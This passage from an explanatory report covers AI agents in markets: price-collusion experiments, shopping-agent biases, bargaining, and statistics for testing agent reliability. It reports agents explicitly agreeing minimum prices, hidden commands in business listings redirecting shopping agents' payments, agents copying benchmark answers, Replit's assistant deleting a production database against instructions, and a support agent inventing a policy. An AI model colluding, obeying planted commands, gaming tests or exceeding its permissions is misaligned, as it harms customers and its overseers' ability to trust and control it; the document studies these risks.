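Here *p*ᵢ is the seller's price, *a* the quality of the product and *a*₀ the appeal of buying nothing. This is the softmax formula again, with *μ* in place of the temperature. When *μ* is small, nearly everyone buys from the cheapest seller.

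With four sellers, a cost of 1 and common settings (*a* = 2, *a*₀ = 0, *μ* = 0.25), the competitive price is 1.33, and each seller earns 0.08 per potential customer. If the four acted as a single monopoly, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. A seller that then cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 for one round, or 0.14 more. If the others return to the competitive price in response, it earns 0.12 less than the monopoly profit in every later round, so two rounds of retaliation more than cancel the gain. Sellers that expect retaliation can therefore keep prices high without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

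### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices as competing sellers for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The agents could not communicate and were told only to maximize long-run profit.

The researchers ran the game 21 times with each of two prompts. In the first, they told the agents to avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the second, they mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases the number of units sold. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, but both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the first prompt, and profits were close to those of a monopoly.

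To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. It set substantially higher prices, so notes about avoiding price wars can raise prices. They may be only a small part of the explanation, however, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

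In August 2026, Anthropic described similar games with three to eight sellers, all with the same wholesale price. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a private channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

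The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because competition also drives sellers of identical goods to the same price, just above cost. Anthropic describes the price matching as collusion but does not report how high the prices were.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether the choice of model matters. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds without communicating, using the demand formula above. Each ran on a cheap model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times. In the table, 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit.

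| Sellers | Profit on this scale | Average price | Runs with stable prices at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers' prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level, where many customers bought nothing, so the sellers' negative profit does not mean that they competed. A regulator who looked only at profits would miss this harm to customers.

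Markets with identical sellers could also reach very different prices. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price, and the other half between 1.6 and 2.2. Random token sampling, the only difference between the runs, caused this split.

Opening prices, by contrast, did not vary for two models. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50, an extreme case of the shared choices described earlier. Four of the all-Gemini markets then stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price. Each seller in those markets earned less than half the competitive profit, while the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

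In mixed markets, the Gemini sellers tended to keep prices high but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged slightly less and attracted more customers. Penalising the seller that leads prices upwards could therefore miss the sellers that profit most.

### How far the pricing games carry over to real markets

Real sellers differ from each other more than the agents in most of these games do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some differences weaken collusion considerably. Two identical agents told to maximise long-run profit raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase was 10 per cent when one agent sought only immediate profit, and 7 per cent when one had less data about its rival's past prices. The number of agents also affected the increase, which was 36 per cent with three identical agents,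 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

Differences between models offer less protection. A larger and a smaller version of the same model still raised prices by 21 per cent, with the smaller one following the larger. In Lee's experiment, mixed markets averaged 31 per cent on the profit scale and uniform markets 40 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the seven mixtures differed significantly from the uniform markets after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, although the market with one seller of each model appeared much more competitive.

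The results for larger groups also conflict. Anthropic reports collusion in games with up to eight sellers, whereas Keppo and colleagues found almost none with five. The private channel may explain some of this difference. Anthropic also does not give separate results for each group size.

The way a seller sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, the case where competition should lower prices most. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full record of past prices, including their rivals', could keep prices high. Other agents received a summary of their own results and chose several prices and a probability for each, which the software used for the next 25 rounds. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the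 competitive level. An inspector who checked only the prompt and the model would miss this difference.

Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that warnings were often not enough to prevent collusion when high prices remained profitable and nothing in the market enforced the rule. Keppo and colleagues report that agents running on GPT-5-mini did respond to explicit instructions against collusion. A marketplace that relies on such instructions would need to check the resulting prices.

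All these games leave out forces that could lower prices. New sellers cannot enter when profits are high, customers cannot bargain, and no manager overrules the agent. Data from real markets show that pricing software can raise prices, though this software was not based on language models. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that petrol stations' margins in Germany rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Keppo and colleagues note that Delta Air Lines has announced the use of generative AI for some domestic fares, but say such uses are too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

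### Shopping agents and the first offer

The pricing games replace customers with a formula that responds smoothly to price. Shopping agents respond less predictably. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a certain Mexican dish from a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, questioned businesses, received offers and paid for one. Each purchase had the value

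*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price, *V* is twice the average price of the items, and *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. A purchase that missed one requirement therefore cost the customer the full price.

When the agents received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total value. They did worse with an ordinary search, and longer lists of results lowered the total value further. Going from three results to 100 reduced it by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

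Every model preferred the first offer it received, choosing it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring a contractor, where it took the first offer in 60 per cent of cases and the third in 13.3 per cent. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could then gain more by replying faster than by improving quality or lowering prices. A marketplace could remove this advantage by holding all offers for a few seconds and delivering them together in random order, although an agent might then favour offers in a particular position in the list.

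In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that shopping agents favoured products in certain positions on a page. They showed agents eight products in two rows of four and shuffled the order. They estimated that, if the products were identical apart from position, GPT-4.1 would choose the one at the top left about 37 per cent of the time and the one at the bottom right about 4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle columns. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce these preferences.

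In Bansal and colleagues' test, however, GPT-4.1 showed almost no preference for any position in the search results. Their agents could question the businesses before deciding, while Allouah and colleagues' agents chose directly from the page, which may explain the difference. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may compare offers more carefully.

Agents that prefer the first offer can also stop prices from falling to cost. Suppose 60 of the 100 milk customers use agents that accept the first offer, which comes equally often from each shop, and the other 40 compare prices. No customer will pay more than £2. The cheaper shop sells 70 cartons, and the dearer one sells 30. At first, each shop gains by undercutting the other, as before. But once the lower price falls below about £1.43, a shop earns more by charging £2 and selling only to the 30 customers whose agents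 see its offer first. The other shop can then raise its price to £1.99, and the cuts start again. Prices keep moving up and down, well above the cost of £1, although the shops don't collude.

### Whose agent negotiates better

When agents bargain, the outcome also depends on which model each side uses. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in the employee market mentioned earlier. Anthropic ran four markets at the same time and carried out the deals from only one. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

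Participants represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, which is substantial given the median price of $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. That difference could be due to chance, since bargaining varies between runs, but the average price differences are based on 161 items that sold in at least two markets.

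The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the sellers who gave them. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues and had received $100 each to spend, so strangers trading for profit might behave differently.

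A generous budget can also weaken an agent's bargaining. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that buyers' agents with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept any offer within the budget instead of pushing for a lower price. Their average discount varied by nearly 9 per cent between budget levels. An owner who tells the agent their maximum budget may therefore pay more than one who gives it a lower limit.

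### When each side adapts to the other

Sellers can adjust their offers to suit how shopping agents choose. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's agent data on competitors' sales and had it rewrite a product's description without changing the product. One rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model the shopping agents used.

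Some sellers may make false claims or hide commands to customers' agents in their business descriptions. When Bansal and colleagues tested hidden commands, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that used them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by this or any other trick in the test.

A change of model can also move customers from one product to another. Allouah and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 per cent of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row of the page to favouring those in the top row. If a million shoppers used that model, some sellers would lose customers that day even though neither their products nor shoppers' preferences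 had changed.

Limited capacity can spread out demand when many agents choose the same supplier. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market rather than a consumer one. On the first day, before any carrier had a record, the customers' agents all chose the same carrier. That carrier's limited capacity then spread the demand within days. Telling the agents how much room each carrier had reduced the concentration and doubled the customers' benefit.

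These experiments measured how each side behaves, but none let both sides keep adapting to each other. In the pricing games, the customers followed a fixed formula. Allouah and colleagues gave the seller one chance to respond, and the agents in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from past sales.

### Service and marketing agents

A service agent can respond differently to identical complaints. Suppose the milk shop's rules allow refunds for late deliveries "where reasonable", and its agent grants a refund for a two-hour delay 70 per cent of the time. Two customers with that delay then get different answers 42 per cent of the time. A customer who asks up to three times, in separate conversations, has a 97.3 per cent chance of a refund. A customer's own agent could keep asking with little effort, so the shop might refund nearly everyone who uses such an agent but only 70 per cent of those who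 ask once.

Such agents have been inconsistent in tests. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao and colleagues had agents handle the same simulated retail cases repeatedly. An agent running on GPT-4o attempted each case eight times and succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of the cases. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current agents.

The two best-known incidents involve wrong answers, and neither shows two customers receiving different answers to the same question. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its website's chatbot, which had told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the website said the opposite. The decision does not establish what kind of software the chatbot used. In April 2025, an AI support agent at Cursor, a maker of programming software, told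 a customer that a new policy limited subscriptions to one device. No such policy existed, and several customers announced they were cancelling before the company corrected the mistake.

For refunds, the shop can replace "where reasonable" with a fixed limit, such as one hour, and apply it with ordinary code. The agent then only has to collect the facts and explain the decision. Recording each decision under the order number would also stop customers from getting a different answer by asking again.

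Marketing agents raise a different problem, because their own offers shape the data they learn from. In a hypothetical example, the shop's agent offers 10 per cent off milk every Friday, and customers' agents learn to wait for it. Friday sales rise and sales on other days fall. If the marketing agent compares the days, it will conclude that discounts sell more milk and offer them more often, although the shop is selling the same amount for less money. The shop could check whether the discount increases total sales by withholding it from a random group of customers and comparing their purchases over a month with those of other customers.

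### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide a precedent for programs that react to each other's actions. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. A joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission that September traced part of the fall to a trader who used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

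High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them to each other. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trades raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. The exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which their price began to recover.

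The 2010 flash crash is a poor guide to how fast a failure would unfold in consumer markets. Traders can buy and resell futures contracts within milliseconds. A product such as milk takes time to deliver, few shoppers resell it, and a shop can often cancel a mistaken order before it leaves the warehouse. The programs in 2010 also followed trading rules, whereas shopping agents interpret instructions in English. However, the futures exchange could stop all trading in the contract at once. Consumer markets lack that protection, because nobody can pause every shop and shopping agent on the open web.

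## Testing a single agent with repeated runs

A company can find many of an agent's weaknesses before release by testing it alone, although this will not reveal failures that occur only with several agents. The company has to run each task more than once, because a single run does not show whether the agent would do the same thing again.

Suppose the owner of the milk shop tries the purchasing agent on the records of 100 past mornings, and 80 of the orders are acceptable. If the agent fails on the same 20 mornings every time, she can look for what they have in common and place the orders on similar mornings herself. If it fails on different mornings each time, she has to check every order. She can usually find out which is the case by running the agent ten times on each morning. The results would not apply to the week in August when the shop closes unless the test included it.

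### How many runs a comparison needs

Testers often want to know whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the necessary number of runs with a standard formula:

*n* ≥ 2[(*z*₁ + *z*₂) *σ*/*Δ*]²

Here *n* is the number of runs for each version, each covering the whole set of tasks. *Δ* is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the score across identical runs. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference where none exists at 5 per cent. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size *Δ*.

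In the 60,000 coding runs described earlier, *σ* lay between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. The formula then gives these numbers of runs per version:

| Difference to detect | *σ* = 0.7 | *σ* = 1.5 | *σ* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. With 500 tasks in each run, comparing two versions to within 1 point at the median *σ* takes 36,000 attempts. A tester who wants a 95 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point gain needs 15 runs instead of nine.

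The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the tester already knows *σ*. Eleven of the twelve groups of runs passed a test of normality, but ten runs per group are too few to detect small departures from normality. The "1" in the table is less useful than it looks, because a tester can't estimate *σ* from one run.

Ranking agents on a single task can take many more runs. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeatedly drew three runs from each of two agents using the same model. The weaker agent had the higher average in 28 to 44 per cent of draws. Telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 runs of each with one model and 113 with another. These figures are probably too low, because the calculation used the widest gaps observed, which luck tends to exaggerate. An owner who needs only one good result can stop much earlier, since keeping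 the best of three runs already helped.

### Variation between tasks, runs and judges

The number of runs is only half of the plan. If a tester picks *N* tasks at random and runs each one *K* times, the variance of the average success rate is

*V*/*N* + *W*/(*NK*)

*V* is the variance of the success rates across tasks. *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, where *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task. Extra runs reduce only the term that contains *W*.

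In the earlier mixture, the agent always solves 14 per cent of tasks, never solves 46 per cent, and solves each of the rest half the time, so *V* is about 0.124 and *W* is 0.1.

| Test | Attempts | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, once each | 500 | 2.1 points |
| 500 tasks, ten times each | 5,000 | 1.6 points |
| 5,000 tasks, once each | 5,000 | 0.7 points |

New tasks are a better use of money than repeats for estimating the average score over all tasks of this kind. Repeats are needed to measure consistency, and they are the main way to improve a comparison of two versions when the set of tasks is fixed. Running both versions on the same tasks also helps, because a hard task then lowers both scores.

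Automated judges add a third source of variation. In the Apple test described earlier, the standard deviation for GPT-5.4 was 1.21 points between runs and 0.95 when the judge scored the same runs again. If variation from the agent and the judge is independent, their variances add, and the agent's standard deviation is about √(1.21² − 0.95²), or 0.75 points. The same calculation fails for Kimi 2.6 because the judge appeared to vary more than the complete test did. Three repeats are too few for a reliable estimate.

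People have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts, because repeated judging does not reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. They also have to check the answer key, as the customer-service tests below show.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper from Princeton University, propose twelve measures that go beyond the average success rate. They group the measures into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

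- Consistency is how far repeated runs agree in their results, their actions and their cost.
- Robustness is how well the agent keeps its success rate when the wording, the tools or the data formats change.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

The measure of outcome consistency is

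*C* = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of runs that succeeded on task *t*. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly.

Suppose the purchasing agent attempts four tasks five times each:

| Task | Successes | *p* | (2*p* − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Monday | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Bank holiday | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
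| Price rise | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Milk shortage | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 1 |

The agent succeeds in 60 per cent of runs, and its consistency is 2.40/4, or 0.60. An agent that succeeded in three of five runs on every task would have the same success rate but a consistency of only 0.04. Consistency is meaningful only alongside the success rate, because the agent gets the maximum consistency score for the milk shortage even though it fails every run.

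The score *C* is also too high when there are few runs. Five coin flips never split evenly, and with five runs per task, an agent that flipped a coin on every run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Replacing *C* with (*KC* − 1)/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of runs per task, removes this bias.

An earlier version of the paper used a formula that gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, even if the agent succeeded in four of five runs. Four readers spotted the error, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard. The scores below use the corrected formula.

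Predictability includes both calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks where it claims 80 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the shop owner decide which orders to check. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had finished, because customers of commercial models often cannot see the models' internal probabilities.

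The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because a rare catastrophe could go unnoticed in an average over many harmless runs.

### Results for 15 models

The Princeton team used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test mentioned earlier. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

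The dashboard gives these ranges across the 15 agents. Apart from accuracy, every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Same outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Similar cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 |
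| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The outcome scores, corrected for the small number of runs, imply that two runs of the same task have different outcomes about 8 per cent of the time for the most consistent agent and 28 per cent for the least consistent. The agents mostly chose the same kinds of action on each run but varied the order.

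Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved greatly over two years while reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in more ways. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Consistency and discrimination improved little, but calibration and safety improved noticeably, which the researchers take as a sign that developers train for them.

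Accuracy and overall reliability are measured on scales that behave differently, which weakens the comparison between them. Most agents start near the top of the robustness scale, which leaves little room for improvement. Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy: the least accurate agent scored 0.80 on it, presumably because it failed most tasks every time. An agent that goes from nearly always failing to succeeding half the time can therefore become less consistent while becoming much more useful. Small changes on τ-bench are also hard to measure because, with only 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost 4 points of accuracy.

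Comparing successive models avoids some of these problems. According to a Princeton University team, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable. The team had reached the same general conclusion with 14 models before it corrected the formula, as AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* reports. The results do not cover models released after May 2026, and each benchmark used only one harness.

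The team also had to stop agents from looking up the answers. Its original harness stored each GAIA answer in a file the agent could reach, and some agents found answers on websites that host copies of the test. An agent that copies the answer every time would look both accurate and consistent.

One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, so reliability needs no separate measures. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that. At 80 per cent accuracy, it still matters whether an agent fails on the same tasks in every run or on different ones, as it did for the shop owner. They also accept that consistency is undesirable for some work, such as suggesting ideas.

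Engineers define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say that the twelve measures do not amount to reliability in this sense, because nobody can yet list the conditions a general agent will meet or agree on what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it defines failure, specifies the conditions and provides evidence for both. The purchasing agent could come close to meeting this standard, because its owner can define a failure as an order that leaves the shelf empty or wastes more than ten cartons, and can limit the claim to three wholesalers and normal weeks. An agent with an open brief on the web has no comparable list of failures and conditions.

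### Changing the wording, the tools and the faults

Repeating an identical task measures only the variation that remains when nothing changes. Real customers phrase the same request differently, and software companies rename data fields. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran the tasks again under three kinds of change and calculated

robustness = min(accuracy with the change / original accuracy, 1)

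The researchers varied the wording by having GPT-4o write five new versions of each instruction, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They varied the tools by changing names and formats but not the data, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". They introduced faults with a program that interfered with 20 per cent of tool calls, mainly by simulating timeouts, server errors and rate limits.

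Across the 15 agents, robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for changes in wording, 0.82 to 1.00 for changes in format and 0.81 to 1.00 for faults. Most agents scored close to 1 on format and faults. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with rewording.

The fault test was milder than its 20 per cent fault rate suggests. In the published code outline, the program that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5 per cent of the time, so the agent would see an error in about 2 per cent of calls. It would see no errors in about two thirds of tasks with 20 calls. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle a tool that stops working.

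The reworded instructions may not always keep the task the same either. One GAIA example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version mentions both France and Paris, which removes most of the puzzle. At a stronger level of rewording, which the main results did not use, one example replaced "3 checked bags" with three bags that the traveller describes as "with me". An agent that then books no checked bags has not necessarily made a mistake. Testers who use a model to generate new wordings should have a person read them.

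Comparing averages can also hide changes in individual tasks. If a new wording makes the agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its robustness is still a perfect 1. Random variation alone changes some results, so a better test runs both wordings several times and compares the results task by task. The purchasing agent's owner could run "keep the shop stocked" and "keep the store stocked" 20 times each on the same records. If the first leads to an order for 48 cartons 19 times and the second only 6 times, the wording affects what the agent orders, even if every order counts as a success.

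### What a clean test says about rare failures

Suppose the agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. A service that handles one million tasks a day could then have up to 3,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show this. Bringing the limit down to one failure a day would take about three million clean runs. If the 1,000 runs include one failure, the limit rises to about 4,700 a day.

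The rule requires runs that are independent and typical of the agent's real work, so repeating a few tasks many times does not satisfy it. Suppose the agent always fails on one kind of task, which makes up one in 500 of the tasks it is given. A test that runs 1,000 different tasks once each has a 14 per cent chance of missing this failure, while a test that runs 100 tasks ten times each has an 82 per cent chance. For failures of this kind, the second test supports a limit no tighter than about 3/100, because it includes only 100 different tasks.

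The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If an automated judge catches only 80 per cent, the limit after 1,000 apparently clean runs rises from 0.3 to 0.375 per cent. The evidence applies only to the system that was tested. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, since the old results may no longer apply. A provider can invalidate much of a clean record by replacing the model behind an agent.

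Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of known incidents, such as when the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against its instructions. They made this argument after the incidents and did not test Replit's assistant. If such a deletion happens once in 10,000 runs, five runs per task would very probably miss it.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

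Testers can study a rare failure by deliberately creating the conditions for it. Engineers call this accelerated testing, and Pan and colleagues recommend adapting it to AI with unusual inputs, deliberate errors and heavier use. Suppose a wholesaler's catalogue lists a price per crate as a price per carton in one task out of 10,000, and the agent then orders the wrong amount 20 per cent of the time. That is one failure in 50,000 tasks, which 1,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly miss. But 100 runs that all contain the faulty price would produce about 20 failures. The tester can then multiply that failure rate by the frequency of the faulty price (0.2 × 0.0001) to estimate 20 failures a day at one million tasks a day. This requires the tester to have thought of the faulty price and to know how often it occurs.

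Counts of past incidents are not enough to estimate that frequency. As Pan and colleagues note, published accounts rarely include how many tasks or tool calls the system handled, so ten known failures could come from a thousand tasks or a billion.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Two requests may both produce only clean answers in testing, even if this probability is one in a million for the first and one in a billion for the second. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate such chances without waiting for a harmful answer to appear.

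They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. If *Q*(*n*) is the largest elicitation probability expected among *n* requests, the forecast has the form

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A*/*n*ᵇ

The tester fits *A* and *b* to the riskiest requests in the sample. Suppose the largest probability is typically one in a million among 100 requests and one in 100,000 among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in requests then reduces −ln *Q* by a sixth, and the forecast for the riskiest of one million requests is about 1 in 780. Small errors in the fit can change the forecast considerably. If each tenfold increase reduced −ln *Q* by a fifth instead, the forecast would be about 1 in 360.

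Jones and colleagues report that they could forecast harmful behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. That range is useful, but a test of 1,000 tasks would support forecasts for only up to one million, which the service above handles in a day.

The method assumes that real requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that the pattern among the riskiest test requests continues beyond the sample. A new group of customers, or a popular web page with hidden instructions, could break either assumption. The calculation is also harder for agents. A harmful result may depend on dozens of model outputs and tool results, and many trajectories can lead to it, so no single token probability gives its chance. Customers of models that no longer report token probabilities would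 have to estimate the chances from repeated runs, and would again face the original problem that some events are too rare to observe.

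## Testing populations of agents in simulation and staged release

When a tester runs one agent alone, the rest of the world stays fixed. The agent receives a stock record and a price list, and its orders don't affect other shops. In real use, each agent's orders affect what the other agents find at the wholesaler. An ordering pattern that is harmless in one shop can therefore cause a shortage when thousands of shops share it.

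Suppose a wholesaler publishes the number of cartons of milk it has left, and each shop's purchasing agent orders an average of one extra carton for every 1,000 that number drops. A tester who sees one agent order one extra carton has no reason to object. Then a broken fridge destroys 1,000 cartons. If 500 shops use the agent, their agents order 500 extra cartons. Those orders lower the stock again, so the agents order another 250, then 125, and so on, and the extra orders add up to 1,000. If 2,000 shops use it, their agents order 2,000 extra cartons, then 4,000, then 8,000, until the warehouse is empty.

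With *N* agents, each fall in stock leads to another that is *r* = *N*/1,000 times as large. If *r* is below 1, the total fall is the first fall multiplied by

1/(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 1 or more, the stock keeps falling. A test of one agent can measure its reaction, one carton per 1,000, but the tester can't predict the group's behaviour from this without also knowing how many agents watch the same warehouse.

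Agents can also harm each other through choices that each make sense individually. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in economics, each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. When Anthropic had agents play the game repeatedly and let them talk, the agents all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same moment, which sharply reduced everyone's reward.

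### Building a population test

A population test puts many agents into one environment, where they can affect each other, and measures what happens to the whole. For the milk market, it needs at least these parts:

| Part | In the milk market | What a test without it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The model, prompt and harness that the shops will use, with different stock records | Choices that all the agents share |
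| Shared resources | One warehouse and one ordering server, both with limited capacity | Shortages and overload |
| Communication | Every channel the agents will have, including files they can all edit | Copied behaviour and false reports |
| Shocks | A lost delivery, a wrong price, a false report of a shortage | Failures that start only under stress |
| System-level outcome | Share of shops with empty shelves, milk thrown away, peak load on the server | Harm that no single order reveals |

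The tester can separate the effect of interaction from that of shared tendencies by running the same agents in two ways. In the first, each agent has its own copy of the warehouse, unaffected by the other agents' orders. In the second, all the agents use one warehouse. If total orders are too high in both, the agents probably share a tendency to order too much, and changing the prompt may fix it. If total orders are too high only in the second, the cause is the agents' effects on each other, and the remedy may be a quota or a change in what the wholesaler publishes.

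The tester also has to run the whole population repeatedly, restoring the stock, the agents' notes and any shared files before each run. Agents that influence each other do not provide independent evidence, so a run with 10,000 agents counts as one observation of the group. By the calculation used earlier for single agents, 20 population runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 14 per cent.

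### Software teams of 10 to 80 agents

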